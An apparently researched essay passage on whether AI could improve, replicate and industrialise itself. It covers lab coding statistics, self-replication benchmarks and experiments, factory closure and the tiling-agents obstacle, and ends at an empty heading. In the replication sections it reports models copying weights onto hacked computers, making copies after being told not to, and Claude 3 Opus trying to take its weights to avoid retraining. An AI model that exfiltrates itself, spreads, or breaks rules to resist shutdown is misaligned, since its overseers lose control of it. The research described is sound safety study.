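Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited more computing and organisational investment for the higher score.

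Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He could be right even if progress hasn't sped up. If research gets harder every year, AI might do a growing share of it and still only keep progress steady. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and his account may just be more enthusiastic than the company's report.

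AI systems write most of the code at both DeepMind and Anthropic, but only Anthropic seems to have accelerated greatly. This supports the view that the amount of AI-written code is a poor guide to the speed of research. The companies' percentages are not comparable, because Google counted code changes and Anthropic graded all kinds of research tasks.

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing grows, would have suggested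 a slowdown.

This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But the same curve could result from AI finding better algorithms, people finding them, or the company using more or better data. The text was OpenAI's own code, and a model that gets better at predicting code may not improve as much at anything else.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised broader doubts about the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated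 how much computing they used.

If Kaplan is right, much of the recent progress came from work AI could take over, since a better algorithm needs no new chip factory. Kaplan's claim may also mean that models' efficiency has improved faster than outsiders thought, and efficiency was the most uncertain number in Tadepalli's estimate of whether progress will accelerate. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the experiments that lead to better algorithms still need chips.

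### What would show that the loop sustains itself

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, expects AI to take over the remaining steps soon. *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, a 2026 article, reports that he sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its successor without people before 2029. On Epoch's scale, AI could then do every step at AL5. Anthropic had no work at that level in August 2026. Reaching it for every step would be a very large change in a little over two years, though the share of work that Claude led also grew quickly, from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

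Such a system would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion, because it might take two years to make a successor that was only slightly better. A laboratory could also have a self-sustaining loop before Clark's forecast came true, if people still chose the questions but each model made those people more productive than the last model had. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a growing share of work done by AI does not demonstrate such a loop, because the improvements from one cycle must increase the capacity to make further improvements.

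Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links: a better model has to supply more research labour, more labour has to make up for limited computing, and the extra research has to produce a better model. Davidson thinks METR's assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first link. It strengthens the case for the second only slightly, because doubling the pace rules out the most severe shortages of computing but not ones that begin a little later. The case for the third also looks somewhat stronger, since some of the recent gains seem to have come from research getting easier.

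A laboratory could test all three links together by keeping its old models. Suppose that a year ago, teams using model A made training 20% more efficient in three months. Today the laboratory gives similar teams the same number of chips and randomly assigns each team either A or its latest successor, C. If the teams with A now manage only 10%, the easy ideas have been used up. If the teams with C manage 20%, the better model has only made up for the harder research, and progress is steady. If they manage 30%, the better model has more than made up for the added difficulty.

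One such result could come from luck or from a single good idea that happened to suit C. A sustained loop would require each new model to beat its predecessors' original results, over several generations, with no more staff or chips. The improvements in C and its successors would also have to come mainly from research by earlier models, which the laboratory could check from its records of who proposed and tested each change. No company has published such a comparison.

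## Whether AI systems can copy themselves unaided

A laboratory that let an AI design its successors could still turn off the computers they ran on. An AI that could copy itself onto other people's computers would be much harder to stop, even if it never designed a successor.

### What a copy needs

To run on another computer, an AI agent has to copy its weights there, the numbers the model learned in training. The computer needs powerful enough chips, and the agent also needs software that gives the model its tasks and carries out the commands it writes. Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 119 gigabytes of weights. It runs on two data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

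Most copying of AI is authorised. Developers run thousands of copies of a model at once and start more when demand rises, and some agents can already start others to share their work. The developer can stop all of these copies because it controls the computers they run on. It could not stop a copy in this way if the copy had its own weights on a computer outside the developer's control.

Whether an AI can copy itself is also a separate question from whether it would do so without being told to. Researchers can test capability by telling a model to copy itself, but to test inclination they have to give it some other task and see whether it makes copies anyway. A capable model with no inclination to copy itself could still be dangerous, because a criminal could tell it to spread.

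### Copying with the door open

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first AI systems to copy themselves completely. The team told each of two downloadable models to replicate itself on the computer it was already using. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B nine times, and neither ever refused. In some failed trials, Llama didn't account for the running model that a working copy needs. In another failed trial, an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle.

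The team left out closed models such as OpenAI's, which people can use only over the internet. An agent that runs on one of these can copy the software around the model but not the model itself. If OpenAI switched the model off, the agent and its copy would both stop.

The team then tested 32 models on a harder version of the task, in which the copy had to run in a separate virtual computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of the models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times, and a model small enough to run on a good personal computer succeeded three times. Models with higher general ability tended to do better.

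Taylor and Dorin's point about surroundings applies here. The researchers supplied the second computer, the login details and the instruction to replicate, and the weights were in an unguarded folder. The agents had to work out how to install themselves and find some missing software. The experiments are good evidence that models released in 2024 could copy themselves under these conditions, but they don't show that any of them could have escaped from a company that was guarding its weights.

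The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested more of the steps, but separately. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, divides replication on the open internet into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights from a protected system
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing a working copy on a new computer
- keeping that copy running and out of human control

AISI tested seven models on 20 types of task. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of them, and on 9 in their hardest form. This measure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed every test of the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to get past realistic protection for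 model weights and to set up lasting copies.

AISI reasons that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail. If a model has a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages and gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four is only about 13%.

The best model's success rate on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they did worst at the later stages. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models losing track of earlier steps.

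### Copying onto a computer the agent has to break into

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, combined several of these steps. They told each agent to break into a second computer and install a working model there. The instructions named the target computer, which was deliberately weak, with a single common flaw and no further defences. Claude and GPT could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models in the table copied themselves.

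| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released the three Claude models within nine months, and the rise from 6% to 81% is far too large to be luck. All three broke into the target in nearly every run, but the older two usually failed to get the new model working, so Claude had become much better at installing a model on an unfamiliar computer. The test shows little about whether it had become better at breaking in, because the targets were too easy.

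Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model can do. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of its runs. But refusals are weak protection. Air and colleagues found that the models refused inconsistently, and anyone who downloads a model can train it not to refuse.

The 81% figure also isn't evidence that Claude can copy itself, because the new copy was Qwen, a weaker model. To copy itself, Claude would have to get its own weights out of Anthropic and then find hardware that could run them.

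After one instruction to the first agent, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy made the next without human help, though the researchers had prepared the computers and arranged for each copy to find its target.

Such a chain would grow only if each copy made more than one other copy, on average, before somebody removed it. This average is much like Burtsev's reproduction number. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and works one time in five. If each copy survives three hours, it makes 0.6 copies on average and the population dies out, but if it survives ten hours, it makes two and the population grows.

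Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be plenty of time. But a copy would also need a computer to break into, and few on the internet have suitable chips. They think the main obstacle would probably be finding suitable computers that are both reachable and vulnerable, though they did not test this.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced its own tests, which it had simplified by removing some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and stronger models completed the whole process. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) struggled to finish it, Reuters reported.

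Anthropic also warned that small models might be only months from replicating on internet-connected household devices. A report by the Utah news outlet KSL gave smart ovens and off-brand Android television boxes as examples. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," Anthropic said, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). This forecast is demanding because even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model used a data-centre chip in Palisade's tests, and a model that fitted into an oven would have to do the same work with far less computing power.

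*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) explains that, outside tests, AI agents have already broken out of the systems meant to contain them and broken into others. Its main example is a 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Oliver Sourbut, who worked on RepliBench, still describes full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

### Whether models copy themselves without being told to

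The largest test of whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models and variants in charge of an online service running on a group of computers. None of the instructions mentioned replication.

In one scenario, an agent was receiving too many requests and had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The usual way to do this is to run more copies of the service, which in this case was the agent itself, so the researchers checked whether it made more copies than it needed. Qwen2.5 72B did so in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time without making extra copies.

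In the other scenario, an automatic process kept shutting copies down to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. Claude Sonnet 4 now made too many copies in nine trials out of ten. Of the 21 models tested in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 18 made at least one copy and 11 made too many at least once, but only seven ever set up a separate service that the shutdowns didn't affect. The others mostly kept adding copies to the service that was being cut back.

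Zhang, Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a threat to a model's survival can override its safety training. The set-up can't show that, because the agents had orders to keep a service running, and a human engineer with the same orders might well have started more copies too. The closed models ran on their developers' computers throughout, so those agents started new instances of a service without copying any weights. A better test would give the same model the job of keeping an ordinary website running. If it made just as many copies of the website, the threat to its own survival probably had nothing to do with the copying in the original test.

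The results were more worrying when the researchers told four of the models not to use any of the shared computing resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Qwen3-32B still made them in nine of ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. The paper says that the Claude models complied perfectly, which contradicts its own results for Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence that some models will break a rule to finish a task, which could be dangerous whatever the motive.

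The researchers then added a threat to shut down any agent that failed. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in three trials out of ten, up from two without the threat. They took this as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

Other experiments gave models a clearer reason to leave. Air and colleagues describe work by Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition, so the situation did produce the behaviour. The Fudan team reported one case in which an agent learned that an upgrade would replace it and copied itself elsewhere, but its task was to keep the system running during the upgrade.

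AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025. In a summary of its results, it also warns that even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could replicate or would try to. Current models therefore seem to copy themselves when someone tells them to, when copying helps with a task, or when researchers construct a strong reason for it. None of this shows that they have a lasting goal of spreading, though Air and colleagues expect training on long tasks to encourage self-preservation, for much the same reason Bostrom gave.

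Capability, inclination and the ability to avoid detection also have to occur together. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on all three and multiplied the scores, so a low score on one greatly reduced the combined score. The combined scores closely matched how often the models pursued harmful goals undetected in simulations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed in this way much less often.

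### Replication in company safety policies

Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul listed replication without human approval among the ways AI could pose severe risks. AI companies have since given it less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that didn't require stricter safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the list of abilities that do require them. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

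Both companies therefore relaxed their rules while models' measured ability to copy themselves was rising fast. There is a case for this, because a copy does harm mainly through other abilities, such as hacking, which a company can test for and restrict directly. But testing and restricting those abilities works best while the company can still correct its mistakes, which would be hard once a model had spread beyond its control. These policies also don't cover other developers' downloadable models, which are the models that copied their own weights in the Fudan and Palisade tests.

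### What copying adds to design

A copied AI is no better than its original, though more copies can do more work. A laboratory can already get that extra work done by running authorised copies on much better hardware, so unaided copying would do little to speed up AI research. It would mainly make AI systems that design their successors independent of the laboratory, and selection could then favour whichever versions spread best.

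An escaped agent would find it harder to design a successor, because training a much better model takes many chips working together, and the agent would have scattered computers with one or two suitable chips each. It could more easily improve the software around its model, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. If it succeeded, it would be both copying itself and designing better versions of itself, but it would still depend on people for chips and electricity.

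## Whether machines can build the factories, robots and chips they need

Software that copies itself uses chips and electricity but doesn't produce either. Once copies filled every suitable chip they could reach, another copy couldn't run until people made more chips. The chips already in use would also eventually wear out.

This dependence on people would end only if machines could do all the physical work needed to build and run computers, from mining ore to repairing power stations. They might do this through a compact factory that makes every part of itself, like the one NASA tried to design in 1980, or robots might take over existing industry one job at a time.

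### NASA's factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California spent ten weeks studying automation for NASA. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), includes a plan for a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. The first factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed there. It would spend its first year unpacking itself into a disc 120 metres across. These are its main parts:

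| Part | Job | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig up soil and haul it to the factory | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separate the soil into metals and other materials | 15 to 76 |
| Fabrication plant | Cast and cut parts | 0.1 to 20 |
| Mobile robots | Assemble and repair machines | 4 |
| Central computer | Control the factory | 2.2 |
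| Solar canopy | Supply electricity | 22 |

The team's full equipment list comes to between 63 and 146 tonnes, based on what it called crude estimates. The team assumed a mass of 100 tonnes and a copying time of one year, then checked that the equipment could plausibly match them. The study is therefore better evidence that such a factory is possible in principle than of how fast one would grow.

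A year here means a working year, which the team counted as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the Moon's two-week nights. If the factories doubled every working year, there would be 512 of them after ten, producing about 51,000 tonnes a year. The team also gave a higher figure of about a million tonnes, which assumes that all the factories work together on each new copy. On that assumption, by the tenth year more than 12,000 factories would be finishing another one every 43 minutes. The lower figure is more believable, because Trammell's point about the engineers who can't double a factory's productivity in ten minutes applies here too.

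The machines would copy factories designed by people, who could improve later copies by remote control from Earth. The team also described versions in which people ran the whole factory from Earth or lived in it.

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the report, later surveyed the field with the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They recall that in the late 1970s the idea was common in popular writing but rare in technical work, where it had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". Making the parts is easier than it sounds, because about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of each other's parts, though one alone can make few of its own. A machinist still has to run the tools and assemble the parts, and replacing the machinist is harder than making the parts.

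### The last four per cent

A self-replicating factory's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. Earlier studies of non-replicating manufacturing plants in space had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. The NASA team expected that a lunar factory might likewise import the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

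Even importing just 4% of its mass can determine how a factory grows. A 100-tonne factory that makes 96% of its own mass needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If 4 tonnes arrive every year, only one factory, or 100 tonnes, can be added a year, however many factories are already working. In the table, one factory starts with no stored parts, each factory can make one copy a year, and unused imports go into storage.

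| Closure | Imports per copy | Factories after ten years, with 4 tonnes of imports a year | Imports needed in year ten to keep doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 11 | 2,048 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 41 | 512 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 401 | 51 tonnes |
| 100% | None | 1,024 | None |

Unless closure is complete, the suppliers of the missing parts control long-run growth, though they could not always stop it quickly. At 96% closure, a stockpile of 1,000 tonnes of those parts would be enough for 250 more factories, or nearly eight doublings from a single factory.

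The missing parts are hard to eliminate because every machine that makes one has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, 0.5 new kinds. The designers have to add 500 kinds, then 250 to make those, and so on, until the total reaches 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new kinds, the total is 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list never ends and the factory can never make all its own parts.

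Rare materials cause a similar problem. The NASA team calculated that a factory built from 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. One built from the 84 elements in the team's model of American industry would need nearly 3,000 kilograms. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms would supply more than 90% of the material, so most of the digging would be for the last few per cent.

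Chips combine both difficulties. They require extremely pure materials and machines that can line up patterns to within a few billionths of a metre, and few of those machines are useful for anything else. One machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than NASA's entire seed, whereas the team tentatively allotted about 3 tonnes to all of the seed's electronics manufacturing. A factory could control its motors with much cruder chips, but a large AI model would be uselessly slow on them. A factory that reached closure by using simple electronics therefore still couldn't make the computers on which AI designs its successors.

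### The industrial explosion

The NASA team pointed out that world industry, with people working in it, already makes all the machines it uses. A whole economy has the closure that a small factory lacks, and robots would not need to reinvent chip-making if they could do the jobs in existing chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, start from there. They argue that robots could build factories that make more and better robots, and they divide the process into three stages:

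1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving advice. Better workers, better-run firms and former office staff moving into manual jobs together raise physical output about tenfold.
2. Robots take over all physical work, including making robots. No single robot copies itself, but a network of factories does.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom, which would be faster because small things take less time to build.

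They expect this to begin after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly, because physical jobs are more varied and there is less data on how people do them. A laboratory can also run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained it, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. So for some time, machines might design far better machines than people could but still need people to build them.

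Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, though one line of their appendix says "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In one calculation, they divide the annual output of American factories by the value of the factories' buildings and equipment. The result is about one half, which implies a doubling time of two years, and they think better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less.

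The other calculation is for a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does the work of six labourers earning $40,000 a year each. It would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost and time of building new factories raises the estimate to about a year.

Both calculations are probably too optimistic about a whole industry copying itself. American factories buy ore, electricity and transport from mines, power stations and railways, which would have to double as well. Davidson and Hadshar also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years, but each of those industries could get its glass, steel and machinery from a much larger economy. If all of industry had to double at once, it would have no larger economy to draw on.

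They expect growth to accelerate because production gets cheaper with experience. They guess from the records of other industries that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The table applies that range to a first doubling time of one year.

| Doublings before growth becomes twice as fast | Time until robots double every 11 days | Increase in robots by then |
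|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 32 times |
| 3 | 5.8 years | 33,000 times |
| 5 | 9.7 years | 34 million times |

To check whether such speeds are possible, Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

However, these records measure cost, and a factory that costs half as much does not necessarily take half as long to build. Davidson and Hadshar put the usual construction time at one to two years, with the fastest large factories taking just under a year. If construction still took a year, doubling the number of robots every month would require each factory to have about 4,000 copies under construction at once. Doubling in days or weeks therefore requires construction times to fall sharply too, which the third stage is supposed to achieve. Nobody has built the machines that stage relies on, which would assemble products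 atom by atom. Even without them, doubling every year or two would transform the economy within a couple of decades.

Energy is more likely to delay growth than to prevent it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as a human body. That much sunlight carries several hundred times as much energy as people use today, but somebody would have to build the power stations and transmission lines as fast as the factories. In NASA's design, the solar canopy makes up about a fifth of the seed's mass.

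Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would be a lasting obstacle, because industry has usually found substitutes for whatever ran short. Governments could cut off a supply much faster than it would run out. Many robot bodies come from China, and in July 2026 the United States moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A country that wanted its own industrial explosion might first have to replace its existing suppliers.

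In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss reasons to expect a self-improving loop to work better in factories than in software. One reason to agree is that a second identical factory doubles output without any new ideas. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a single kind of equipment could hold back everything else if it improved slowly and had no substitute. Chip plants are an obvious candidate, since every robot needs chips and the AI directing it needs more.

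### What robots could do in late 2026

An industrial explosion also requires robots that can do the work. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots that Parada (2026) called the company's most capable yet. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands.

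According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robot succeeded 96% of the time, but the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the production line. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, the robot would get 20 in a row right only 44% of the time, so people would still have to catch its mistakes.

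Results on other tasks varied widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had never succeeded at closing the lid or sweeping up the rubbish.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

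Astra succeeded every time at the task closest to factory work, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Limp cloth is much harder to handle than a rigid part, and a factory that made its own machines would contain many cables and hoses, which are also flexible.

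Robots have recently improved very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's odds of beating a fixed reference system rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. But Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that robots were slow and that most tasks on real robots were unsolved.

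A three-month burst is a short basis for a forecast, and robotics forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, quote an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. They also found that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were meant to expose failures, and a factory is more orderly than a home, but a robot could make similar mistakes about a machine it was supposed to repair.

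No robot built or repaired another robot in these tests. The results are good evidence that robots can begin to take over simple, repetitive factory jobs, and that the list of such jobs they can do is growing quickly, but very little evidence about whether they can do the skilled maintenance and construction work required before factories could run without people.

### Space probes and gray goo

A self-replicating space probe would need complete closure, because nobody could send it spare chips at another star. Freitas argued in 1980 that a probe with a 433-tonne seed could achieve this. The NASA team considered it far harder than building a lunar factory. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe a type of probe that would plan its own research and make replicas to explore further stars. They calculate that a spacecraft with as much computing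 power as a human brain might weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes by the 2050s. The copies would have to reproduce that computer from whatever rocks they found. Signals from Earth would take years to arrive, so people would have to settle almost everything before launch.

Molecular machines raise the opposite worry, that replicators might have everything they need around them. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, whose assemblers Bostrom relied on, warned that tiny replicators might spread out of control and turn living matter into copies of themselves, which he called the "gray goo" problem. In 2004 he told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. He and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. They said a fixed factory fed with purified chemicals would be easier to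 design and more efficient, and would stop when the chemicals ran out.

Drexler backed away from his warning about gray goo because he thought sensible engineers wouldn't build it, but he did not claim that it was physically impossible. His later design makes low closure a safety feature, since a machine that depends on special supplies can't spread to places that lack them.

### What would count as a factory that reproduces itself

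Companies may soon announce that robots are building robots, but the claim could mean very little. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. *Are self replicating machines feasible* sets a much higher standard for full closure, under which the factory must make every component of itself and all the tools needed to make those components.

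A convincing demonstration would start with raw materials and keep a record of everything that entered the factory, including software updates and visits from engineers. It would also have to run for several generations. Suppose a factory can make everything except the diamond tips for its cutting tools, and starts with a box of 100. Its first copy would work with tips from the box, and the next few might too, so the fault would show only when the box was empty. Investigators could find such gaps sooner by giving each copy only what its parent had made.

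A factory's imports should be reported by type as well as by weight. A factory that bought 1% of its mass as steel could probably find another supplier or learn to make it, while one that bought 1% as advanced chips would still depend on the most complicated industry people have built. A network of factories could pass the same test if it included the mines, power stations and chip plants and needed no human workers. Its growth rate could then be measured from the time each generation took, instead of inferred from the price of a robot.

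## Whether people can foresee and limit what machine designers make

If machines could both design products and build the factories that make them, people could no longer hold development back by refusing to supply parts. Human influence would then depend mostly on what people had foreseen and what limits they had already set.

### Predicting a stronger player

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought people could foresee very little. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, expected technology to create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He argued that people's ways of thinking about the future would stop working at that point. He had met this problem as a writer in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about a person with superhuman intelligence to John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution"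 and was by then a magazine editor. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky narrowed Vinge's claim. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because anyone who could do that could play chess as well as Deep Blue. But they knew that it would steer the game towards positions it rated highly. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, they could therefore predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. Chess ratings also let people predict results without knowing any of the moves. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% over many games.

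This helps planners somewhat, but they rarely know as much as Deep Blue's programmers did. The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue could only choose moves. Suppose people ask a machine to design a cheaper bridge, and it produces one that no engineer understands. They can be fairly confident that the bridge will be cheap, and they can test its strength by driving loaded lorries across it. But they have much less reason to be confident about anything they forgot to ask for or test, such as how the bridge behaves in a rare wind.

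Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the machine's goal, which may not be the goal people meant to give it. People can still limit what a machine can do, since even a perfect chess player loses from a bad enough position. For example, they can decide which computers an AI can use without predicting its plans.

### Why a machine cannot easily vouch for its successor

A machine, like a person, must approve the design of a cleverer successor without knowing exactly what that successor will observe, think or do, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out.

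A machine that designs its successor would care how the successor turned out. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a machine that loves books and could be changed into one that enjoys burning them. The machine resists because it judges the change by its present goals, and by those the change would be a disaster. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that changes its goals to gain an advantage over a rival that can read them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general tendency goal-content integrity. If he is right, a machine would try to pass its goals on to its successors, and the goals people chose at the start might survive many redesigns.

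However, a machine that wants its successor to share its goal may not be able to build one that does. In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how hard it is to be certain that a successor will share the goal. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* explains that an agent "tiles" if it creates similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Suppose a parent machine acts only when it can prove, in a formal system called T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that follows the same rule and also uses T.

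1. The parent can't list everything the child will do, so it has to prove a general claim, that whatever the child does will be safe.
2. It knows that the child will open a dam, for example, only if T proves that opening the dam is safe.
3. To conclude that opening the dam really is safe, it needs a guarantee that if T proves this, it is true.
4. The parent reasons in T, so T would have to supply this guarantee about its own proofs.
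5. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves this statement, the statement is true", then T also proves the statement itself. So T would prove that opening the dam is safe, even if there were a town just below it.

A system that guaranteed all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. If T is consistent, the parent can't get the guarantee it needs to approve the child.

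A parent that reasons in T plus the assumption that T's proofs are true can approve a child that uses only T, a weaker system. But that child could approve only a successor that used a still weaker system, so each generation would lose some of its power to reason, much like the countdown in Alexander's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several ways around the obstacle but found only partial solutions.

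A machine that tested its successors instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, would avoid the obstacle but have to accept some risk that a redesign changes its goals. If that risk is 1% per redesign, the original goals have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. If it is 0.1%, they have a 90% chance. A designer might need to examine several hundred successors to tell these two risks apart.

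### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

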